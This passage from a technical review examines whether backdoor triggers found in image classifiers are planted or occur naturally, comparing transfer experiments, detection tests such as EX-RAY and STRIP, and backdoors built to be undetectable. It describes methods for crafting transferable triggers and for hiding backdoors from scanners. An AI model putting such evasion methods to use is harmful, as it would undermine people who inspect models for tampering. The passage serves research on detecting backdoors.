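Patch size and the choice of target have therefore been shown to affect the results meaningfully. The rest of the explanation is conjecture, including how much the clean models' training helped keep small patches below 80%, which matters most for the TrojAI conclusion.

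### An experiment that could decide

A decisive experiment would vary these conditions one at a time on the same task. Researchers could train eight clean models of one architecture on a ten-class traffic sign dataset, one for each on/off combination of adversarial training, correctly labelled polygons and weather effects. For each clean model and patch size, they would also train a poisoned counterpart that differs only in having a planted trigger.

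The researchers would then run the same search on every clean model, looking for a natural trigger for each of the 90 class pairs and ten all-class targets, at five sizes from 0.2% to 5% of the image. This would take 500 searches per model and 4,000 in total, fewer than the 6,480 patches that Reese and colleagues optimised for Round 11. Repeating some of the searches with the patch fixed on the sign would show how much freedom of position adds to the success rate. The researchers should publish the success rate for every target, so that readers can see both the typical class and the worst one. They should also choose the best targets on one set of photographs and measure success on another, because the highest of 90 noisy results will overstate the true success rate.

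*Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) points out that a pattern optimised on a poisoned model may use either the planted backdoor or an unrelated adversarial shortcut, and that its success rate doesn't show which. The researchers should therefore measure planted triggers in the poisoned twins by stamping the original pattern on new images, and search for natural triggers only in the clean models.

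If small patches matched the success rates of planted triggers for most targets in the ordinarily trained models, but not in the protected ones, the 80% limit would result from NIST's training. If they did so for only a few targets, the VGG16 trigger would be a real but unrepresentative danger, and Reese and colleagues would be right about the typical class. At the smallest sizes, planted triggers would almost certainly stay ahead, because an attacker can train a model to respond to a single pixel. The result is much harder to predict at around 1% of the image, where the evidence conflicts.

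## Transfer from one model to another

Researchers say that a pattern *transfers* when it works on models that were not used to find it. A planted trigger, such as the yellow square, works because somebody trained one particular model to respond to it, so it should do almost nothing to a model trained only on clean images. A natural trigger should transfer if it works because of something in the training data, since other models trained on that data have probably learned the same thing. If it instead exploits a quirk of one network's weights, it should fail on other models.

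Liu and colleagues hold that natural triggers consist of the target class's own features. If so, the triggers should work on any accurate model of the same classes, even one trained on different photographs. Tao and colleagues suspect that the triggers consist of accidental regularities in a dataset, in which case they should work on models trained on that dataset and less well on models trained on other data. No firm prediction follows from Reese and colleagues' view, because ordinary adversarial patterns transfer only sometimes.

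In some cases, a planted backdoor trigger works on more than one model. Two models trained on the same poisoned images will both respond to the trigger, and so may two models adapted from the same tampered original.

Partial transfer is hard to interpret, because the success rate doesn't fall in proportion to what the models share. In the earlier toy calculation, the target class trails by 6 points on average, with a standard deviation of 2. Suppose a trigger adds 12 points on the model used to find it, which gives a success rate of 99.9%. On a second model, only the shared part of that effect counts.

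| Points that the second model shares | Success rate on the second model |
|---|---|
| 9 | 93% |
| 7 | 69% |
| 5 | 31% |
| 3 | 7% |

A quarter of a trigger's effect could therefore come from something both models have learned, even if the trigger fails almost completely on the second model.

The kind of pattern matters too. Most of the strongest transfer results are for whole-image patterns, so they say less about stickers.

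### Models trained on the same images

Tao and colleagues took eight downloaded CIFAR-10 models and searched for triggers that worked on three of them at once (a VGG-13, a ResNet-18 and a GoogLeNet), so that the triggers would not depend on a peculiarity of one model. They used 100 images to make two patches and two filter-like changes of colour and texture. Each kind had an all-class version, which aimed to change the label of any image to "cat", and a class-pair version, which changed the label of dog images to "cat". On the other five models, most of the triggers succeeded more than 70% of the time. The all-class filter was weaker on three of those models, but it still changed the labels of about half the test images.

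Cats and dogs are similar classes, so the class-pair triggers had a fairly easy task.

In a second test, Tao and colleagues trained three models, each on a different random 80% of the training images. They searched for a class-pair patch on each model and tried it on all three.

| Patch found on | Success on model A | Success on model B | Success on model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95.2% | 93.2% | 96.3% |
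| Model B | 85.9% | 91.8% | 91.5% |
| Model C | 81.6% | 80.9% | 93.1% |

The patches averaged 93% on their own models and 88% on the others. Model A's patch did better on model C than model C's own patch, so the search on model C had not found the strongest patch. All three patches were mostly blue. If the two classes were again dogs and cats, as the description suggests, blue is unlikely to be a feature of cats and looks more like an accidental regularity in the photographs.

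Tao and colleagues conclude that the dataset is an important cause of natural triggers. The results are good evidence that these patches don't depend on chance events in a single training run, but weaker evidence about the role of the data, because the experiment hardly varied it. Two models trained on random selections of 80% of the training set share about four fifths of their training images. All the models in both tests also learned the same ten labels from photographs collected by the same people in the same way. The patches could transfer because they contain real features of the target class, because they contain an incidental pattern in CIFAR-10, or because convolutional networks share a weakness that has little to do with the data.

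Ge and colleagues varied the data more when they tested CleanSheet, their method of building a trigger on several substitute models. They trained the substitutes on one half of the images and the model under attack on the other half. The trigger still succeeded 93.9% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 75.8% on CIFAR-100. In another test, they split CIFAR-10 unevenly so that the substitutes and the model under attack had different distributions of data. The average success rate over 18 models was 95.4%, compared with 98.7% when both used the same data.

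They also varied the overlap between the two sets of images, and report that the attack succeeds more often as the overlap grows. Their figures for CIFAR-100 follow this pattern less clearly. The trigger worked 91.0% of the time on a model trained on half of the images, when 40% of the dataset was common to both sets. It worked 99.0% of the time on a model trained on 80% of the images, although only 30% of the dataset was shared. Another combination reached only 39.1%, so their statement that the attack always succeeds on CIFAR-100 is too strong. These figures cover a single architecture, but they suggest that the trigger works without shared images, and that a model trained on more examples of each class may be easier to fool. Both points fit the feature account better than the idea that models memorise the same few odd photographs.

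### Models of an unfamiliar design

Ge and colleagues built their triggers on ResNet, VGG and MobileNet networks, then tested them on two families not used in the search, ShuffleNet and RepVGG. On CIFAR-10, the triggers succeeded between 97.4% and 99.9% of the time on these two families, about as often as on the original three. Success averaged 95.0% on models that read house numbers and about 92% on models that classify German traffic signs.

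The attack was harder on ImageNet, where the attacker had training photographs from only 100 of the 1,000 classes and the trigger had to work on 15 models that classified all 1,000. Ge and colleagues report an average success rate of 70.3%, but they count an image as a success if the target class is among the model's five most probable labels. By the usual standard, which requires the target to come first, the average is about 43%, with rates for individual models ranging from 15% to 60%.

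How the attacker built the trigger greatly affected how well it transferred. When Ge and colleagues removed the two parts of their method that make the substitutes learn from one another and combine what they have learned, the success rates on four CIFAR-10 models fell from between 93% and 99% to between 25% and 53%. They also tried two older methods that compute a whole-image perturbation on a single network. These perturbations succeeded at least 78% of the time on the network they came from, but averaged only 30.1% and 38.0% on 18 others. All of these models were trained on CIFAR-10. Poor transfer may therefore mean only that the search found a weakness specific to one network, and that a better search could have found one that the networks share.

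It is also unclear how far these results apply to stickers. Ge and colleagues describe the trigger as small and pasted onto the image, but volunteers who noticed it often took it for a watermark or a reflection, so it apparently looks more like a translucent overlay than a solid patch. In a physical test, the researchers printed whole altered images, photographed them with a phone and gave the photographs to the models, but did not place a printed trigger next to a real object. They report an average success rate of 68.2% on ten models, while their full results cover 18 models and average 63.5%, with a VGG-11 at only 21%.

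### A pattern made from class names

*One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) goes further and assumes an attacker who has neither the model nor any of its training images. Its method, UnivIntruder, needs only the class names, a collection of unrelated photographs and a public model called CLIP. From a very large number of captioned pictures, CLIP has learned to represent images and text as lists of numbers, which are similar when a caption fits a picture. It can therefore sort photographs into any named classes without further training.

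The method optimises one fixed pattern that covers the whole image. It adds the pattern to unrelated photographs and measures how CLIP's representation of each one shifts. The best pattern shifts the representation in the direction from the name of the photograph's actual content to the name of the target class, and matches the names of other classes as little as possible. If the target class is "hen", CLIP therefore has to associate the pattern with "hen" whatever photograph lies underneath.

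Xu and colleagues tested why this works on other models by leaving out one part of the method at a time. The complete method succeeded on 63% to 85% of images in four families of ImageNet models. Without random distortion of the images during the search, it succeeded on at most 12%, presumably because the pattern had come to depend on exact details of how CLIP processes an image. Without the names of the other classes, it succeeded on 14% to 25%. Measuring the final representation instead of the shift lowered the success rate by 11 to 21 percentage points, which they attribute to biases in the unrelated photographs that the shift cancels out.

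| Models under attack | Photographs used in the search | Target class | Average success rate | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny-ImageNet | Ship | 96.5% | 99.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | Bicycle | 94.5% | 98.2% |
| Caltech-101 | ImageNet | Barrel | 85.8% | 92.1% |
| ImageNet | Other classes from a larger ImageNet collection | Hen | 67.1% | 85.1% |

Xu and colleagues report a total of 85 models, but their counts for the four datasets add up to 101. The weakest result was 27.5%, on an ImageNet model.

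The pattern could change each colour value by up to 32 steps out of 255, about three times the limit that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used in 2016. People can usually see a pattern of that strength. With a limit of 16 steps, the average success rate fell to about 71% on CIFAR-10 and 30% on ImageNet.

Xu and colleagues added the "hen" pattern to a photograph of a monkey behind a fence, and a VGG network gave "hen" a probability of 35% and "partridge" 26%. They also submitted 100 altered photographs to Google's image search, which returned hens, other birds or hen-like objects for 53 of them. Three chatbots from 2023 and 2024, asked what was in the pictures, named a hen and nothing else in 16% to 52% of cases. The pattern probably contains features that many separately trained systems associate with birds. If it only pushed each model into a large region of image space that happens to have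 the label "hen", there would be no reason for so many of the near misses to be birds. The results are therefore good evidence for the feature account, at least for strong whole-image patterns.

The result is weaker evidence that a trigger can work without any shared data. Xu and colleagues excluded ImageNet's classes from the photographs they used in the search, but CLIP itself had learned from about two billion pictures from the web. Those pictures must include many hens, and may well include some of ImageNet's photographs. The attacker didn't need the training data because CLIP had already learned from something similar. Still, a quirk of CIFAR-10 is unlikely to explain a 96.5% success rate for a pattern made with CLIP's help from other photographs.

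### Some targets transfer much better than others

The averages depend heavily on the target class. Xu and colleagues tested five target classes on each of three datasets and averaged the results over seven families of models.

| Dataset | Success rate by target class |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Truck 98.5%, cat 96.3%, car 95.6%, horse 90.6%, dog 90.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | Bicycle 93.6%, tiger 89.1%, motorcycle 86.5%, cup 78.7%, road 40.5% |
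| ImageNet | Hen 69.7%, sombrero 69.1%, jeans 67.0%, amphibious vehicle 64.4%, Labrador retriever 23.0% |

They attribute the low rates for roads and Labradors to the features that models use to recognise these classes. Some classes depend on robust features, such as colours or broad shapes, which an adversarial pattern can't easily reproduce.

This explanation doesn't fully account for the "road" result. With the same pattern, vision transformers, which share the design of CLIP's image model, classified 93.1% of images as "road", while ResNets classified only 14.6% that way. The pattern evidently contained features that strongly indicated "road" to the transformers but had little effect on the ResNets.

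The low success rate for Labradors may have a simpler explanation. ImageNet has more than 100 breeds of dog, and "Labrador retriever" was among the five most probable labels for 63.4% of the images with the pattern. The pattern may often have led the model to classify a photograph as another breed of dog. Xu and colleagues make a similar point about the label for hens, which competes with those for roosters and partridges. The success rate for one label can therefore be low even when the pattern often transfers to similar labels.

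### Patterns that work on only one model

In a test on street scenes, patches almost completely failed to transfer between models. *Cross-Model Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-time Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (Shekhar, Devkota and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models that label every pixel of an image as road, car, sky and so on, all trained on the Cityscapes collection of street photographs. Each model had a separate patch optimised for it. The patches measured 200 by 200 pixels, covered about 2% of the image and always sat in the centre.

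The damage is the drop in a model's score, which is the overlap between the area the model assigns to each class and the true area, divided by the total area the two cover and averaged over the classes. A perfect model scores 1. One model scored 0.684 with a random patch and 0.299 with the patch optimised for it. Every patch lowered its own model's score by at least 0.035 and any other model's by at most 0.002. Three of the seven models were small, medium and large versions of the same design, and even they were immune to one another's patches.

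So training two models on the same data is not enough to make a patch transfer between them. Tao and colleagues also found that patches from a ResNet-50 rarely worked on a vision transformer, although both had learned from CIFAR-10. But unlike triggers, the street-scene patches had no target class. Shekhar and colleagues optimised them to cause any error, so nothing in the optimisation favoured the features of a particular class. They also optimised each patch on a single model, which gave poor transfer in Ge and colleagues' tests as well. Shekhar and colleagues plan to optimise patches on several models at once. If patches with a chosen target still failed to transfer after that, the case against shared features would be much stronger.

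High transfer rates may also be partly due to how researchers set up their tests. Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting*, reviewed 18 earlier attacks and found that most of the tests used substitute models with the same training data and labels as the models under attack, which a real attacker may not know. To remove both advantages, they collected about two million pictures from the web for ImageNet's classes and trained their own substitutes. Some of these could distinguish only two classes, for example "tank" and "not a tank". Whole-image patterns made with these two-class substitutes lowered the accuracy of ordinary ImageNet models by an average of 11 to 21 percentage points, depending on the version of the method.

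The criticism applies to nearly all the results above, even though a fall in accuracy is not comparable to a success rate for a chosen target and a substitute with two classes is a severe handicap. Tao and colleagues used one dataset throughout, and Ge and colleagues trained their substitutes on part of the same dataset as the models they attacked. UnivIntruder partly avoids the data problem, but the attacker still has to know the class names. The exact names seem not to matter much, since Xu and colleagues found that rewording them, such as "heavy-duty lorry" for "truck", weakened the attack by at most five percentage points.

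### Transfer without a target class

Models that analyse tissue samples can be used to test whether an attack transfers between networks that different groups trained separately. In *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) attacked seven large networks that turn an image of tissue into a list of features. A hospital or laboratory can then train a simple classifier on these features for its own task, such as telling cancerous from normal tissue. The researchers used one network, UNI2-h, to compute a single faint pattern for the whole image that would make its features as different as possible from those of the original.

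On images of bowel tissue in nine classes, the pattern reduced the accuracy of the classifier based on UNI2-h to 12.3%, close to the 11% expected from guessing. It also made the classifiers based on all six other networks less accurate. One fell from 97.2% to 25.5% and another from 96.4% to 48.7%. Accuracy dropped by about 20% on a collection of tumour images that Wang and colleagues had not used in the search.

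The pattern caused wrong answers spread over several classes, in a different way for each network, so it is not a trigger, which would send images to one label. It transferred even though it did not target the features of any class. Separately trained networks can therefore share a weakness that is unrelated to a target, possibly because most networks of this kind are vision transformers that learn by similar methods. This means transfer alone does not prove that a pattern consists of class features. Patterns that produce the same or closely related labels in many different models are stronger evidence.

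Wang and colleagues also found a trade-off that may explain some of the failures elsewhere. When they removed the random masking that kept the search from relying on details of UNI2-h, the pattern did more damage to UNI2-h and less to the other networks. Optimising a pattern for the best result on one model may therefore make it transfer less well to others.

### Planted triggers on clean models

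None of these experiments tested whether a trigger planted in one model also fools a clean one. Researchers may see little reason to test this because they would naturally expect it to fail, and the indirect evidence supports that expectation. Black and noisy squares in the background had no effect on the TrojAI models, half of which were clean, and random pictures of flowers raised the error rate of a clean ImageNet model only modestly. Triggers such as a Post-it note or a single bright pixel should have no more effect.

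The prediction is less reliable for triggers that an attacker has designed with a clean model in mind. Tao and colleagues mention planted attacks that combine poisoning with adversarial perturbations. Such a trigger might already push clean models partway towards the target class, with poisoning strengthening the effect. It could then partly transfer even though it was planted.

The opposite mistake, taking a natural patch for a planted trigger, is more likely. An inspector might find a small patch in a suspect model, try it on a clean model for the same task and see no effect. A planted trigger would produce this result, but a natural patch found by searching a single model could easily produce it too.

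## Tests that try to tell natural from injected triggers

An inspector with one suspect model and no comparable clean one can't test whether a trigger transfers, but can look at what it does inside the model. If poisoned training creates a response that ordinary training doesn't, natural and injected triggers should affect the neurons differently. Liu and colleagues built a test called EX-RAY on this idea. It counts a trigger as natural if the trigger consists mainly of features that separate the source class from the target class.

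### Swapping neurons between classes

EX-RAY tests whether a class-pair trigger that a scanner has already found is natural and should be dismissed. It uses a few clean images of both classes and a single layer late in the network, where neurons respond to fairly abstract features. A "neuron" here is a whole feature map, the grid of values that one filter produces across the image.

Let g be the part of the network up to that layer and h the rest. Let a be an image of the source class A, and b an image of the target class B. A mask M has one entry between 0 and 1 for each neuron, and it must satisfy two conditions:

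h((1 − M) · g(a) + M · g(b)) = B

h((1 − M) · g(b) + M · g(a)) = A

Copying the chosen neurons' values from the target image into the source image must change the label to B, and copying them the other way must change it to A. A mask entry of 1 copies a neuron's value completely, 0 leaves it unchanged, and anything between blends the two images' values. Copying every neuron's value always works, so the program starts with all entries at 1. Gradient descent then shrinks the sum of the entries, with a heavy penalty whenever either swap stops working. The program pairs the images at random, and the same mask has to work for all of them.

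The swap has to work in both directions because a model can change its label either when evidence for the target increases or when evidence for the source decreases. In one clean model, masks that had to work in both directions shared many neurons, but masks that only had to work in one direction shared just one, even though the trigger resembled the target's symbol.

The full test then has three steps:

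1. Find the smallest mask that swaps clean source images with clean target images. Call it M₁.
2. Find the smallest mask that swaps source images without the trigger and the same images with it. Call it M₂.
3. Call the trigger natural if the overlap, the sum of min(M₁, M₂) over all neurons, is more than a fraction β of the smaller mask's sum.

Suppose a layer has five neurons, M₁ is (1, 1, 0.5, 0, 0) and M₂ is (1, 0.8, 0, 0, 0.6). Their overlap is 1.8, which is 75% of the smaller mask's sum, 2.4. With β at 0.6, EX-RAY would call this trigger natural. If the percentage is too low, EX-RAY also checks whether each mask works in place of the other. It still calls the trigger natural if each of the four swaps works on more than 80% of images.

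Liu and colleagues illustrate the test with two models from Round 2 of the TrojAI competition. Model 7 is poisoned, and its planted trigger is a purple polygon on a traffic sign. A scanner recovered a small trigger for it, and EX-RAY kept the warning because the masks M₁ and M₂ had little in common. Model 123 is the clean model whose two blue octagons differ only in their central symbol. Its masks were largely the same, so EX-RAY dismissed the trigger.

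A simpler test would measure how closely images with the trigger resemble real target images inside the network. The natural trigger in the clean model was farther from the target images (a distance of 0.74) than the injected trigger in the poisoned model (0.59), the opposite of what the test assumes. When the researchers compared only the neurons that a standard method ranked as most important, the distances were nearly equal, at 0.21 and 0.22. Those neurons matter for recognising a sign in general, whereas EX-RAY looks for the ones that distinguish two particular signs.

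### How well it works and where it fails

Liu and colleagues ran EX-RAY on the warnings from ABS, an existing scanner. They had set ABS to look for fairly large triggers so that it would miss few planted ones. The percentages below are calculated from their counts.

| Models and planted triggers | False alarms removed | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Round 2, polygons | 91% | 22% |
| Round 2, filters | 89% | 22% |
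| Round 3, polygons | 78% | 15% |
| Round 3, filters | 88% | 30% |
| Round 4, polygons | 85% | 23% |
| Round 4, filters | 88% | 27% |
| ImageNet, patches | 100% | 0% |

The last column gives the share of ABS's correct detections that EX-RAY threw away, although the paper describes it as an increase in misses of 0 to 30%. The number of misses grew by much more. Of the 276 Round 2 models with polygon triggers, ABS alone missed 22, and ABS with EX-RAY missed 78. The perfect ImageNet result comes from only 7 poisoned and 17 clean models.

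Adding EX-RAY to ABS still raised accuracy from 71% to 88% on the Round 2 polygon models and their clean counterparts, where calling every model clean would have scored 67%. ABS's warnings were correct 54% of the time on their own and 91% of the time after EX-RAY filtered them. Some simpler comparisons of neurons also reached about 84% accuracy on these models, so the internal difference doesn't depend on one way of measuring it.

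EX-RAY inevitably mistakes an injected trigger for a natural one when the trigger uses the features that separate the two classes. In one poisoned model, the source and target signs differed mainly in whether their border was red or white, and EX-RAY classified the injected trigger, a red polygon, as natural. It makes the opposite error when two classes are so similar that almost any small change to the image changes the label. The scanner then finds a pattern that resembles neither class, and EX-RAY classifies it as injected.

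The test probably also errs when a network has learned several ways to tell the classes apart. M₁ is only the smallest set of neurons that separates them, so a natural trigger that uses a different set would look injected.

An attacker can also cause the first kind of failure on purpose. Liu and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 model with a planted patch and added a penalty that pushed the model's internal response to the patch towards its response to real target images. With the strongest penalty that still left a usable model, EX-RAY could catch the poisoned model only by also flagging 13 of 20 clean ones. The poisoned model's accuracy was 82%, down from 89% under the weakest penalty, which a buyer might notice.

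EX-RAY still flags a trigger made of natural features if those features belong to a class other than the target. In a "composite" attack, the planted trigger for "bird" combined a car with an aeroplane. The scanner recovered something with wheels, and EX-RAY kept the warning because birds don't have wheels. It caught all five models with this kind of backdoor and reduced the false alarms on 20 clean models from 20 to 4. EX-RAY tests a trigger's features, which are usually a good clue to its origin but don't prove it.

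A repair experiment also suggests that natural and injected triggers differ internally. Liu and colleagues retrained five clean and five poisoned CIFAR-10 models to ignore the triggers a scanner had found, with the same budget for each. The average size of the smallest trigger rose from 25.8 to 60.2 in the clean models and from 19 to 97 in the poisoned ones. The clean models also lost more accuracy, 2.8 percentage points compared with 1.0. Both results would be expected if natural triggers rely on features the model needs to classify ordinary images, though the experiment included only ten models.

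### Defences built for injected triggers

Many defences assume that a planted trigger behaves unlike anything in a normal image. Tao and colleagues applied several of them to natural triggers, and most did badly.

STRIP checks each image as it arrives by laying many clean images over it and recording how much the predicted label varies. A planted trigger should keep producing the target label whatever lies on top of it, so a label that hardly varies is suspicious. Tao and colleagues set the threshold so that STRIP wrongly rejected 1% of clean images, then tested it on 20 clean ImageNet models with 1,000 triggered images each. STRIP let through fewer than a fifth of the triggered images in only 4 of the 20 models when the triggers were all-class patches, in one when they were class-pair patches, and in none when they were changes of colour and texture.

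Activation clustering divides all the images that receive a given label into two groups by their values in the last hidden layer, and treats a clear split as a sign that one group carries a trigger. Sets that contained images with natural triggers scored no higher than sets without them, and many clean sets scored higher.

Fine-pruning removes the neurons that are least active on clean images, on the theory that a backdoor uses neurons the model doesn't otherwise need, and then briefly retrains the model. Tao and colleagues pruned CIFAR-10 models and searched for natural triggers again. The new patches worked as well as those found before pruning. Colour and texture triggers were slightly weaker, with a large drop in one model.

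The three methods work differently, but Tao and colleagues explain their failures in much the same way. A planted trigger adds something foreign, such as a coloured square, and the model learns a separate response to it. A natural trigger uses features the model has already learned from ordinary images. It therefore blends with the features of other images in STRIP, sits among ordinary images in the last hidden layer, and depends on neurons that pruning leaves in place. Because a single cause explains all three results, this is reasonable evidence that the two kinds of trigger differ inside the model.

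For STRIP, however, a difference in strength would explain the result just as well. In the toy calculation from earlier, the target class trails by 6 points on average, and a trigger that adds 9 succeeds on 93% of images. If overlaying another image halves the trigger's effect, the trigger succeeds on only 23%, and the predicted label varies a lot. A trigger that adds 20 would still succeed on 98% after losing half its effect. STRIP would therefore catch the strong trigger and miss the weak one even if both used the same kind of feature. Tao and colleagues relied on earlier work for evidence that STRIP catches planted triggers, and did not plant triggers of matching strength in the same models.

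The pruning result has a different weakness. Researchers usually test whether a poisoned model has been repaired by checking if the original trigger still works, whereas Tao and colleagues looked for new triggers after the repair. Their test is much harder to pass, and poisoned models may fail it too.

### Smoothing the classifier

*Poisoned Classifiers Are Not Only Backdoored, They Are Fundamentally Broken* (Sun, Agarwal and Kolter, 2020) proposes a search method that might separate the two kinds of trigger directly. The method first smooths the classifier, which generally means adding random noise to many copies of an image and combining the predictions. It then looks for changes that alter the smoothed classifier's output, and these reveal a pattern similar to the planted trigger. According to the paper, the method doesn't break clean classifiers.

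Tao and colleagues tried the smoothing method on one clean ImageNet model, and the triggers it produced succeeded only about 2% of the time. They count this as a failure because they were looking for natural triggers. All 54 clean models in their study had at least one, so this model probably did too. For an inspector checking a model for tampering, the same result would be desirable, because the method did not mistake a natural trigger for an injected one.

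Noise could plausibly have this effect because it masks faint patterns. A natural trigger made of fragile low-level features would disappear, while a model trained to react to a solid coloured patch would still react. But a natural trigger that looks like a junco's beak should also survive the noise, so the method may separate fragile triggers from robust ones rather than natural from planted. One clean model is far too few to tell. A useful experiment would be to run the method on a large collection of clean and backdoored models, such as TrojAI's, and count how often it mistakes natural triggers for planted ones and planted triggers for natural ones.

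### Many triggers for one backdoor

*Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) suggests that patterns other than the planted one can activate a backdoor. It argues that poisoned training creates a region in the model's feature space (the internal values just before the final classification) that many different changes to an image can reach.

To find the way in, the researchers take clean images and the same images with the planted trigger, and average the internal values φ of each group. The *backdoor direction* d is the difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1:

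d = (average φ with trigger − average φ without) / ‖average φ with trigger − average φ without‖

They tested the direction d on a ResNet-18 with a planted white-square trigger. Moving the internal values of clean images along d raised the average probability of the target class from about 7% to nearly 100%. They then searched for faint image changes that both produce the target label and move φ along d. On CIFAR-10, these alternative triggers succeeded on 92% to 100% of images, depending on the model and the kind of planted trigger.

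The alternative triggers also survived repairs. Two defences, BAN and NAD, reduced the success of the original triggers on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 to between 8% and 21%, which is mostly close to chance. Triggers found by a new search still succeeded on 63% to 87% of images. Tao and colleagues had reported that NAD fails to remove natural triggers, and here it also fails on poisoned models when the attacker can search again. Part of the apparent difference between natural and injected triggers therefore comes from how researchers test repairs.

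Ordinary targeted attacks, which aim for the target label without using d, did nearly as well on some models. With a perturbation limit of 8/255, they succeeded on 97% to 99% of CIFAR-10 images for three of the four kinds of planted trigger, but only 22% for the fourth. Attacks that accept any wrong label rarely ended at the target class, so the region isn't close to most images.

It is unclear how much of this success is due to the poisoning, because the researchers report no targeted attack on their clean models for comparison. The alternative triggers are made separately for each image, so they are standard adversarial examples with an extra requirement, and such attacks are often very successful on clean models too.

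The paper's definition of the backdoor region adds to the difficulty. The paper first defines the region as a part of the feature space that receives the target label, but later as all of the feature space that receives that label. Under the second definition, every clean model has a backdoor region for every class.

The researchers tested the planted triggers on clean models, which fills a gap in the evidence on transfer. The success rate was close to chance, about 10% on CIFAR-10 and 0.5% on a data set with 200 classes. They conclude that the clean models have no inherent backdoor region, but this doesn't follow, because patterns other than the planted triggers may still work. If a white square does nothing in a clean model, that shows only that nobody trained the model to respond to white squares.

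### Looking for the direction in clean models

Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026) studied these directions more closely in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*. A vision transformer divides an image into small squares and passes information between them in a series of layers. For each layer of a poisoned model, the researchers computed the average difference that the planted trigger makes to the internal values. They then tested whether this direction controls the backdoor. In 33 models with strong backdoors, adding the direction to the internal values of clean images made the models assign 94% of them to the target class on average. Removing it from the weights cut the trigger's success from 98% to 7%, while accuracy on clean images fell only from 82.8% to 82.0%.

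The planted direction looks like a separate mechanism because removing it barely lowers overall accuracy, but even a large drop in one class out of 100 has little effect on that average. An appendix lists figures that appear to be for the target class alone. In the CIFAR-100 models with 5% poisoned images, the share of real target-class images classified correctly fell from 91% to 70% for one planted patch and from 90% to zero for another. Even a planted direction therefore seems to overlap with what the model uses to recognise the target class.

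Karayalçin and colleagues also checked whether ordinary adversarial examples follow the backdoor direction. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions coincide and 0 when they are unrelated. For two nearly invisible planted triggers, the adversarial examples that ended at the target class had similarities of about 0.7 to 0.8 in the middle layers. For a planted patch, the similarity was 0.03 there and reached only 0.27 near the output, where any image given the target label would shift somewhat towards the backdoor direction. An ordinary attack may well exploit a faint planted backdoor by accident, but there is little sign that it exploits a planted patch. However, the attacks in this experiment made faint changes to the whole image, and a freely optimised patch might behave differently.

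Neither study measured a backdoor direction for a natural trigger in a clean model. One could compute it the same way, by comparing the average internal values with and without the natural patch. Two averages almost always differ, so the existence of a direction would prove nothing, but where it points would be informative. If natural triggers consist of class features, the direction should be close to the difference between real source images and real target images, and removing it should make the model much worse at recognising the target class. If they exploit large empty regions of image space, the direction could point elsewhere, and removing it should have little effect on that ability.

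EX-RAY's masks come closest to such a measurement so far. M₂ records which neurons carry a natural trigger's effect in a clean model, and in model 123 they were mostly the neurons that separate the two classes. But a mask doesn't show whether the trigger pushes those neurons in the same direction as a real member of the class would. Karayalçin and colleagues suggest looking for shared directions towards other classes to study non-robust features. That would be close to the missing experiment, especially if run on clean models.

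### Backdoors built to be undetectable

All these tests rely on traces that current attacks leave unintentionally. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) presents Sparse Backdoor, an attack designed to hide such traces. Goldwasser and colleagues had proved that a backdoor can go undetected even by someone who inspects all the weights, but only in simple networks with random weights. Sparse Backdoor works on trained convolutional networks and vision transformers.

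It leaves most of the network unchanged and alters only the fully connected layers at the end, which turn features into class scores. The attacker picks a secret direction s that involves only a few of a layer's inputs, and optimises a faint trigger that shifts the features along s. The altered weights amplify this shift and pass it on to the target class. To hide the change, the attacker also adds random noise. If w is one column of the original weights, η the noise and ξ a random strength, then the proof compares two models:

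noisy clean copy: w + η

backdoored model: w + η + ξ · s

Detecting the backdoor is at least as hard as a problem called sparse PCA. In that problem, one is given a cloud of points in a space with very many dimensions and must decide whether it is equally wide in every direction or slightly stretched along one unknown direction that involves only a few coordinates. Anyone with a program that could detect the backdoor could solve sparse PCA by scaling the points, adding them to the original weights and running the program on the result. Many computer scientists believe that no efficient program can solve sparse PCA when the stretch is weak enough, although nobody has proved it.

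Choudhary and colleagues prove that, if sparse PCA is hard, any efficient program's advantage over guessing in telling the backdoored model from the noisy clean copy approaches zero as the layers become very wide. The result covers networks with a fixed number of fully connected layers and gives no figure for a layer of a particular size.

It also does not compare the backdoored model with one straight from ordinary training. An inspector could distrust any model whose weights contain unexplained noise. The researchers reply that a sound detector must pass the noisy copy because it gives the same labels as the original clean model. In their experiments, the two agreed on 97% to almost 100% of images. But if honest suppliers rarely add noise, an inspector who rejects noisy weights would wrongly reject few of their models.

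The experiments covered nine combinations of network and data set. A scanner's advantage is the absolute difference between the share of backdoored models it flags and the share of noisy clean copies it flags. Three scanners, including Neural Cleanse and UNICORN, had an average advantage of 0.12. For example, a scanner that flags 32% of backdoored models and 20% of noisy clean copies has an advantage of 0.12.

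Simply measuring accuracy would often have worked better. In a ResNet-18 that reads house numbers, the backdoor lowered average accuracy from 94.3% to 85.2%, while the noisy clean copy stayed at 94.3%. Anyone with a set of test images could usually tell those two models apart. The guarantee is meant to cover every efficient test, including this one, so the convolutional networks in the experiments were evidently too small, or their backdoors too strong, for it to apply. The vision transformers came closer to meeting the guarantee. On CIFAR-10, their accuracy fell only from 97.5% to 97.3%, and the trigger worked on 99.6% of images.

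The attack also makes planted triggers harder to tell from natural ones. The attacker optimises the trigger on the clean network's features before changing any weights, so the trigger may already work a little on the clean model. In six of the nine combinations, it sent no more than 2.8% of images to the target class in the clean model. In the other three, the average was between 11.6% and 28.6%. For the vision transformer on CIFAR-10 it was 18.6%, and the spread between the ten runs suggests that the trigger worked almost every time in about two runs and hardly ever in the rest. In the runs where it worked, the attacker had apparently found a natural trigger and then planted a backdoor with the same trigger.

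The argument rests on Choudhary and colleagues' definition of a clean model as one that does its task and doesn't respond to a trigger that an attacker planted. They say that whether a model is clean depends only on its behaviour. This is a problem because a clean model with a strong natural trigger can behave just like a backdoored one. If behaviour alone decides, such a model is backdoored, as Tao and colleagues maintain. If it is clean because nobody planted the trigger, then whether a model is clean depends on its history, which a list of its labels for every possible image would not reveal.

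## How often clean models are mistaken for backdoored ones

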